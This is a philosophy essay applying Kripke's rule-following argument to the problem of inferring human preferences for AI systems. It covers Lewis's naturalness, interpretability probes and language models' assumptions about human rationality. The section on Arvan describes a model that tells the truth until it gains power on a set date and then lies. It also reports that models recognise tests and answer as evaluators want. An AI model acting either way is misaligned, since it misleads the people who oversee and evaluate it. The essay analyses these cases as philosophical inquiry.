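The most popular reply to Kripke is that you meant addition because you were disposed to give sums. You were disposed to say 125 before anyone asked, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. This reply adds nothing against the theorem, because a policy is already a complete list of a person's dispositions. It would help only if dispositionalists could say which dispositions count. Kripke's three objections to their view, known as finitude, error and normativity, each have a counterpart for preferences.

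Finitude is a problem because people die before they can finish adding very long numbers. If quus differs from plus only for numbers that long, nobody's dispositions distinguish the two. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay on the way there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be the same glass there, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess if she had a brain like that, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion.

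Jared Warren offered a better answer in 2020. As Guardo explains in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (2021), Warren points out that long additions consist of short steps. You are disposed to add each pair of digits and carry the one, even if you would die before reaching the last pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the policy covers every situation, but real people have no settled choice between two city plans that would each take a century to read. An AI system that designs cities might have to make that choice for them. Even if we knew someone's planner, two reward functions could both match every choice she could ever make and still rank the plans differently.

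Warren's answer doesn't work well here, because we have no rule for combining preferences like the one arithmetic has for combining digits. Asking her to compare the plans street by street and then adding up the results assumes that the value of a city is the sum of the values of its streets. But someone who prefers cake to fruit at any given meal may not want cake at every meal for a year.

The problem of error is the one most like the theorem. Smith answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19, because she always forgets to carry. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she means a function without carrying, and 28 is correct. We have to choose between saying that she means addition and makes mistakes, and saying that she means this other function and computes it correctly. We face the same choice with the person who takes cake.

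| Behaviour | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smith says 19 + 19 is 28 | She means addition and forgets to carry | She means a function without carrying and computes it perfectly |
| Someone takes cake | She would be better off with fruit but gives in to temptation | She would be better off with cake and chooses well |

In both rows, someone has to say what counts as a mistake, and a longer list of the person's dispositions won't do it.

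Finally, Kripke objected that dispositions show only what you will say, not what you should say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning creates real obligations, but Guardo needs only the weaker claim that you should say 125 if you care about getting the sum right.

Reward functions do better on this point. Once we have one, we can calculate what the person should choose by its standard, and her regret measures how far she falls short. It is harder to show that the reward function is hers.

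"Normative" therefore means something different in the two arguments. For Kripke, the norm applies to the speaker. If she means addition, then 125 is right and 5 is wrong, whatever she actually says. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the observer makes the normative assumptions. Even "she picks the better option nine times out of ten" depends on such an assumption, because no observation of her choices shows which option is better. In both arguments, though, the norm is the standard for calling something a mistake.

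### Normal conditions and informed choices

Warren responds to the error problem by counting only your dispositions in normal conditions, when nothing such as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-bending chemicals in the air is interfering with your thinking. He defines normal conditions without mentioning meaning, since meaning is what he is trying to explain. On his account, you mean addition if, in normal conditions, you give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases and wrong answers become a smaller and smaller share of the total as you repeat the problem.

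The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone sober who reliably says 125 could still mean a quus-like function and be reliably wrong. Normal conditions would have to rule out infinitely many such functions, and it is hard to see how they could unless we add that people in normal conditions mean addition, which makes the account circular.

Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, describes a function that matches quus on your prime-numbered attempts at a problem and addition on all the others. If you always say 125, you depart from this function on 25 of your first 100 attempts, but on only about 8% of your first million, because primes become rarer. The share keeps falling towards zero, so your answers are stable by Warren's definition whether you mean addition or this function. Warren also admits that people can make mistakes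 in normal conditions. Berg asks what makes these answers mistakes if dispositions in normal conditions set the standard.

Even if Warren's conditions pick out addition, Guardo asks why those dispositions should count and not others. You are also disposed to give certain answers when drunk, and those dispositions are just as real. We can't reply that your sober answers are the right ones, because they are right only if "plus" means addition.

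Warren's account is harder to defend for preferences than for arithmetic. Sober adults rarely get the same small sum wrong every time, but cake tempts them even when they are sober. His conditions would therefore exclude drunken text messages from the evidence about what someone prefers, but not choices made under temptation.

An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* raises a question much like Guardo's. A person's policy includes what she would do after propaganda, drug injections or coercive brain surgery. In one pair, she is rational throughout and the drug changes what she wants. In another, her wants stay the same and the drug stops her from acting on them. Both pairs fit her whole policy, so we need a further assumption to call the drug a form of manipulation.

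The same problem affects proposals to give people what they would choose if they were informed and clear-headed. Suppose the cake eater would choose fruit after a good night's sleep and an hour of reading about diet. The policy already includes this choice. The reading may free her from temptation, or it may make her choose badly. She may also want cake at dinner and fruit after reading, and be rational both times.

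We also have to ask how much we can change someone before her choices stop being evidence of what she wants now. Guardo compares an ordinary glass with a diamond cup. The cup would break if we first gave it the structure of glass, but that doesn't make it fragile now. An hour of reading probably leaves the woman much as she was. Learning everything that bears on her life might take decades and change her a great deal, and her choices would then be more like the altered cup's breaking.

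I think the proposal is best understood as a normative assumption, and quite a useful one. If we accept that people choose well when informed and clear-headed, we can infer from her choice of fruit that fruit is better for her, and treat taking cake at dinner as a mistake. This is a much weaker assumption than that she is always rational. But we can't learn from her choices that sleep and reading improve them, and if "clear-headed" just means "choosing what she really wants", the proposal is as circular as the repaired version of Warren's.

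### Looking inside the agent

Perhaps we should look at how people make their choices. Another appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing as though he has them. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the winner the money. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other.

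The appendix gives two programs that Alice might be running. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Anyone reading the code would say that Alice wants money if she is running the first program and wants Bob if she is running the second.

The two programs would behave differently if Alice had strong cards and Bob looked nervous. The card-reading program would call, and the Bob-reading program would fold. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, knowing which program Alice runs tells us what she wants only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Brains have no variable names, and even a program's names can be changed without affecting how it runs. If we rename "chance of winning" as "chance of losing" in the card-reading program, it looks like the program of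 someone who wants to lose and is terrible at judging her cards.

Kripke considered a similar reply, that you mean addition because you contain a machine that adds. He objected that real machines are finite and break down. If a calculator's gears slip and it shows 5, we call this a malfunction because we know what its designer intended. Without that knowledge, we could just as well say it had correctly computed a different function.

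Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, argues that we usually can't tell exactly what a machine values by looking at its state. He uses an old example of a frog that snaps at a small metal ball, whose brain might represent a fly, food, or just a dark spot on the retina. Following Daniel Dennett, he suggests that richer senses narrow the possibilities. If the frog snaps only at things that are also warm, "dark moving spot" no longer explains its behaviour. Similarly, a machine rewarded for the sight of paperclips might settle for a photograph of them, but a machine rewarded only when it also feels the wire and hears the clips land more plausibly values real paperclips.

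This would help an assistant decide whether someone wants cake or just sugar, since it could offer her a sugar-free cake and see whether she takes it. But the reasoning about the frog assumes that it is trying to catch what it snaps at. An anti-rational frog with excellent senses would snap at exactly the things it wanted to avoid.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about AI systems, whose internal workings we can know almost completely. He proposes "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes and wants. Some methods already do part of this for beliefs. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the network's activity whether a square held a black tile. When they altered the activity to indicate a white tile, the network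 made moves that suited a white tile.

The researchers could train the probe because they knew what was on the board. To train a similar probe for goals, they would need examples in which they already knew what the system wanted. Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals without this information. He suggests a principle that might connect the two: roughly, a system desires an outcome if its actions would bring that outcome about were its beliefs true. This principle is close to charity, and it excludes anti-rational planners by definition.

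Looking inside the brain could still help a great deal if it keeps goals and planning separate. But we would have to decide what makes something a goal, and Armstrong's button-pressing agent shows that even a complete algorithm may not settle this. Altering the brain and watching the results wouldn't avoid the problem, because a policy already specifies what people would do after brain surgery.

### Agreement between people

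The solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf accepts that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition. We say that she does when her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes aren't bizarre. Such talk is useful when we buy five apples, because we want a grocer who counts as we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection that the problem recurs, since a sceptic can also ask what makes it true that the community follows one rule for agreement and not a quus-like alternative.

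Armstrong and Mindermann also appeal to agreement, as evidence that people share normative assumptions. They use these assumptions to explain how people judge each other's wants and mistakes. In Kripke's solution, agreement replaces the facts about meaning, but the shared assumptions don't replace the facts about what anyone wants.

Agreement is also a worse test of preferences than of sums. Someone who answers 5 when everyone else answers 125 has made a mistake, but a person can prefer fruit to cake without being mistaken, even if everyone else prefers cake. Applying the test only to how people pursue their goals would require separating goals from methods first, which is the original problem. Communities can also agree and be wrong. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and a machine that learned from its members before then which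 desires were errors would have learned to treat homosexual desire as one.

### Arvan's argument about language models

The philosopher Marcus Arvan uses Kripke's argument to claim that nobody can reliably align language models with human values. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both, so he concludes that no test could have told them apart. (The date has passed, but any later one would do.)

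Arvan's problem is about the function a model has learned, and so about what the model will do. If someone solved it, developers would know how their model behaves in every situation and could check whether it was dangerous without working out its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is about what people want, and it remains even when we know everything they will do.

Arvan's argument seems to prove too much. Everything your most honest friend has told you is consistent with her telling the truth until 2030 and then lying. If examining a model's internal workings doesn't help, as he argues, then examining her brain wouldn't either. So either nobody can reliably understand their friends, or evidence can favour one hypothesis over another even when both fit it.

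Arvan partly accepts the comparison with people. He says that we can adequately align models only in the way we align each other, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But our evidence that deterrence works also comes from the past. It is consistent with people responding to punishment until 2030 and then stopping, so his argument would rule out his remedy too.

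A better reason to worry about tests is that models can recognise when someone is testing them and give the answers they expect the experimenters to want, as Scientific American also reports. This is a specific reason to think that a model will behave differently outside the test. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) draws the more modest conclusion from quus that a model's correct use of a word in situations like those in its training data doesn't by itself justify expecting the word to keep its meaning in very different ones.

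Without a reason of this kind, most of us would dismiss the idea that an honest friend will start lying in 2030, because always telling the truth seems simpler and more natural than telling it until a particular date. People who test language models can make the same judgement.

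## The reversed reward function, and whether naturalness singles out the right one

"Simpler" and "more natural" sound interchangeable. But Kripke rejected an answer to his sceptic based on simplicity, while Lewis defended one based on naturalness.

### Green, grue and plus

Something is grue if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. All our observations of emeralds so far are consistent with their being grue, and everything we have said about them is consistent with our using "green" to mean grue.

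In one sense, grue is as good a property as green, because the things in any collection share at least the property of belonging to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes Lewis's complaint that properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". He thought that a small minority, the natural properties, mark real similarities and explain what things cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Electric charge is perfectly natural, green is less natural, and grue is less natural still.

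Lewis used this distinction to answer Kripke in *New Work* (1983). Adding 68 and 57 is doing the same thing as adding 2 and 3, but "quadding" them is doing something different, because quus has one clause for small numbers and another for large ones. This makes quadding "worse by a disjunction", and so less eligible to be what someone intends. If nothing else about you points either way, you intend to add.

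You could still intend to quadd, for example if you decided tomorrow to do it from then on to tease philosophers. But that would take a deliberate decision, whereas addition is the default interpretation. Lewis applied the same idea to desires. We should interpret someone as wanting a long life, not as wanting a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks.

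Lewis thought that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation correct. He wasn't making a claim about human psychology, that we first work out what people want and then find that they tend to want natural things.

### Two reasons why simplicity fails

Kripke objects to appeals to simplicity because simplicity can help us guess a hidden fact, but his sceptic denies that there is a fact about what you meant. The course handout *The paradox and the solution* (2020) summarises the objection, which uses an example from physics. We can't see electrons, so we choose the simplest theory that explains what we do see. A being that could observe electrons directly wouldn't need to. But according to the sceptic, as *Kripke's Wittgenstein's skepticism about rules and meaning* explains, even what an omniscient God would know about you couldn't establish that you meant plus.

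Armstrong and Mindermann's reason is different from Kripke's, which was that simplicity is the wrong kind of consideration. They allow that the woman who takes cake may really want something, and they use simplicity to guess what it is, but they find that it gives the wrong answers. The theory that she wants nothing is close to the shortest available, and the reversed pair is about as short as the original.

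Lewis avoids Kripke's objection because he doesn't treat naturalness as a clue to what you meant. Naturalness might also answer the theorem better than simplicity does, since it concerns what a preference is about rather than how long its description is. "Whatever she in fact does" is a short description, but it covers a very mixed collection of actions.

### Testing the rival pairs

That description gives the rational pair's reward function for her whole life. It covers taking cake, losing her keys and sending drunken text messages, which have nothing in common except that she does them. So naturalness counts heavily against the rational pair, and equally against the anti-rational pair, which penalises the same mixed collection. A pair that uses one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest defeated the rule about equal complexity. Naturalness counts even more against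 this pair, because its definition adds a disjunction, as the definition of quus does.

Naturalness is less useful for ruling out the indifferent pair, because a person who wants nothing has no strange desires. The indifferent planner may be unnatural, since it is just a list of everything the person does, but the correct planner contains every human bias and isn't very natural either. Lewis had a better reason for rejecting this pair. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) quotes a later paper in which he says that common sense limits which basic desires people can lack, as well as which they can have.

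The reversed pair is the hardest case. If a reward function ranks dishes by how healthy they are, its reversal ranks them by the same property in the opposite order. The reversal adds no new category and no arbitrary exception, such as a different ranking on Mondays, so whatever makes the original natural makes the reversal natural too.

Charity does better here, but it has a weakness that naturalness can correct. Suppose a woman makes 100 choices between a healthier and a less healthy option. She takes the healthier one 90 times, and the other ten times she chooses a dessert.

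| What she might want | Choices that serve it | Is it fairly natural? |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 90 | Yes |
| Ill health | 10 | Yes |
| Health, except at dessert, when she wants ill health | 100 | No |
| Health and sweet things, with sweetness mattering more at dessert because there is more of it | 100 | Yes |

If we assume that her choices mostly serve her wants, we can reject the second row but not the third, which fits better than the first. Naturalness rules out the third row but not the second. Together, the two principles remove the perverse explanations and leave two ordinary ones, in the first and last rows. In the first row, she wants health and gives in to temptation, so an assistant should serve fruit. In the last, she knows what she likes, so it should serve cake.

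We could avoid relying on charity if maximising were more natural than minimising, but it is hard to see why it would be. Engineers train neural networks by minimising a quantity called loss, and could describe the same process as maximising its negative. Anders Celsius's original temperature scale put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100, and it worked for people who knew that higher numbers meant colder temperatures. To say that a person maximises her reward function rather than minimises it, we have to assume that people tend to bring about what they want.

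A result in the philosophy of language has a similar structure. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud examines the theory that our words have whichever meanings best combine naturalness with fit to our usage. Sud takes a word that applies to nothing, such as "unicorn", assigns it a perfectly natural property that nothing actual has, and then changes the meanings of the logical words so that every sentence still means what it did before. The new meaning of "unicorn" is at least as natural as the old one, so Sud concludes that we must also require the logical words to have natural meanings.

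In a compatible pair, the planner compensates for changes to the reward function, so the pair still produces the same behaviour. Requiring planners to be natural wouldn't exclude the reversed pair, because minimising a reward function isn't bizarre in the way that Sud's altered logical words are.

### Who chooses the basic properties

Simplicity doesn't explain naturalness by itself, because how simple a property is to describe depends on the vocabulary. Suppose a language had single words for "grue" and for its counterpart "bleen" (blue until the date and green afterwards). Its speakers would find our colours complicated, since they would have to describe green as "grue until the date and bleen afterwards". We can say that green is really the simpler property only if we say that some vocabularies are better than others.

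Armstrong and Mindermann face the same difficulty with programming languages. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes the question of which languages are reasonable as a long-standing open problem. Building the right answer into the language would be cheating. Lewis can deny that his appeal to natural properties is cheating, because he also needs them for other purposes, such as explaining what makes something a law of nature.

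The drawback of this independence is that the properties that matter to physics are very different from the ones that matter to people. Defining friendship in terms of properties like electric charge would take an extraordinarily long definition, while defining entropy would take a much shorter one. An observer who chose the most natural reward function might conclude that people want to increase entropy, since their behavior does increase it. Lewis wanted "give and take" between naturalness and other considerations, which seems essential, but someone then has to decide how much weight to give each.

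### Objections, and a version without the metaphysics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections to Lewis's answer, including Boghossian's that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both properties and mathematical functions. Green things resemble each other, but it is less clear what it means for sums to resemble each other. This objection matters more for planners than for reward functions, which concern things like cake and health. Whether maximising is more natural than minimising is a question about mathematical functions, so even someone who accepts natural properties might think it has no answer.

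Another objection is that if naturalness helps to determine what you meant by "plus", it is puzzling that you are such an authority on what you meant. You know straight away that 125 fits, without working it out from a theory about the structure of reality. Lewis could reply that people recognised water long before they knew what made it water. The objection is weaker still for preferences, because people are often wrong about what they want.

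J. R. G. Williams has raised a problem that seems more serious for an assistant. As Sud reports, Williams points out that we can keep every predicate's natural meaning but shrink what "everything" covers. Suppose a woman wants everyone to be well. "Everyone" could mean all people, or only those whom her actions could ever affect. "Well" is equally natural in both interpretations, and all her choices fit both. But an assistant may be able to affect many more people than she can, and it would treat them very differently depending on the interpretation it adopted.

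James Shaw has recently defended a version of Lewis's answer that uses the everyday notions of regularity and uniformity instead of a metaphysical theory of natural properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way to continue "the clearly good applications we make".

Shaw's idea could be quite useful for preferences, because it starts from cases that are clearly good. Suppose we assume that making a sandwich instead of injuring yourself is a good choice. This assumption rules out the reversed reward function for that choice, and regularity rules it out for similar ones. Armstrong had objected that each such fact still leaves a vast number of possible reward functions. But most of them combine sensible preferences in the cases we have checked with strange ones elsewhere, and requiring regularity excludes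 them. So we might need far fewer assumptions than Armstrong feared, though we would still need the first few, and choices about dessert would not be among the clear cases.

### What Lewis wanted naturalness to do

Elliott argues that critics have misread Lewis's theory of interpretation, partly because his 1974 paper about Karl presented it badly. Hattiangadi, for example, imagines the correct interpretation as the best compromise between three voters. Ms Charity cares whether Karl's beliefs fit his evidence, Ms Rationalisation cares whether his actions fit his beliefs and desires, and Ms Naturalness cares only about how natural the contents of his attitudes are.

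Elliott objects that none of these voters accounts for what Karl would have done if he had seen something else. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if the circus never comes to town, because he is in a state that would make him run away if it did. For Lewis, evidence and behaviour belong to a single causal network, so we can't score them separately.

On Elliott's reading, the theory has two parts. The first consists of principles of fit, which require, for example, that a state we call a desire, together with the person's beliefs, should typically cause actions that serve it. The second consists of principles of humanity, which mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. They limit which basic desires a person can have (a basic craving for a saucer of mud makes no sense), which hypotheses she finds plausible before seeing any evidence, and how gerrymandered her thoughts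 can be. Naturalness is relevant only to the last of these limits, and Elliott thinks it "serves mostly as a distraction".

Lewis's argument shows why he needed a tie-breaker. Suppose two possible worlds are identical in everything Karl will ever see or do, but distant strangers flourish in one and suffer in the other.

| | Probability that they flourish | Value to Karl | Probability that they suffer | Value to Karl | Expected value |
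|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Karl | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | -10 | 8 |
| Perverse Karl | 0.1 | -10 | 0.9 | 10 | 8 |

The perverse Karl thinks that the strangers are probably suffering, and he is glad. Since the totals are the same, the two Karls behave identically, and both are perfectly rational. So fit can't exclude this kind of reversal. Naturalness doesn't obviously exclude it either, because suffering is no less natural than flourishing. The principle about which basic desires make sense is what excludes it.

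If Elliott is right, Lewis relied on other principles to rule out a reversed sign, so naturalness's inability to do so is no criticism of him. But those principles are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Lewis only sketched them.

### Whether different learners form the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis in machine learning resembles Lewis's view. John Wentworth proposed in 2021 that the world lends itself to certain summaries, and that a wide range of learners, human or artificial, will arrive at roughly the same ones. For example, to predict how a gas will affect something across the room, you need its temperature and pressure, not the position of every molecule. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system might acquire our concepts of health and friendship without anyone defining them.

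There is some evidence for convergence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found that as language models improve, the things they represent as similar increasingly match those that vision models represent as similar. The match was still weak, at about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translated one model's numerical representations of text into another's without training on matched examples. But the models had learned mostly from human writing, so they may agree because their training data was similar.

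Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give evidence on the other side in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared small networks that produced the same picture of a skull. People had evolved one of them by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, and changing a single connection in it could open and close the mouth. A network trained by the standard method had no such tidy organisation. So learners can produce the same output without having similar concepts.

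Even if agents' concepts converged completely, that wouldn't determine what any of them wants. Two chess players have the same concept of checkmate, but each is trying to checkmate the other.

### What language models have absorbed

Language models are trained on many human judgements about what people want and where they went wrong. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested several models in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024). The models' predictions of people's choices between gambles followed expected value more closely than people's actual choices do. In another test, the models inferred a person's preferences from that person's choices. Their inferences correlated strongly with those that people drew from the same choices, probably because people also tend to assume that others are rational.

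These models are now old, and newer ones may well predict choices better. But a better score wouldn't exempt a model from the theorem, because any test of preference inference needs an answer key, and the key has to come from people's reports or judgements about what someone wants. A model that scores perfectly reproduces those judgements, along with the normative assumptions behind them and any mistakes they contain.

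That could still be very useful. A model trained on enough complaints from people who say they shouldn't have eaten the cake may identify temptation that a formula for noisy rationality would miss. Its developers have to decide whether the complaint or the choice is better evidence of what the person wants.

They also have to know what the model means. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have concepts that we lack. They imagine a system that studies medical records, weather and traffic to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a cause that doesn't fit our categories, such as disease or violence. They argue that even when a system's output is in English, we can't assume its words mean what they would mean if we used them. A system that writes "Lucie is high risk" may be expressing something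 else.

Cappelen and Dever claim only that this is possible, and they think we could find ways to communicate. We might match an alien concept with a similar one of ours, or learn to use the alien concept ourselves. But alien concepts would make it harder to give a system instructions such as "do not harm humans", because the system might have no concept of harm. They suggest looking for a substitute by checking whether facts about human flourishing determine what the alien concept means, and by considering what role the distinction between flourishing and non-flourishing lives plays for us.

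A concept of benefit would pass the first check as easily as a concept of harm, since the same facts determine both. We could tell which concept the system had only by seeing whether the system used it to choose what to bring about or what to prevent.
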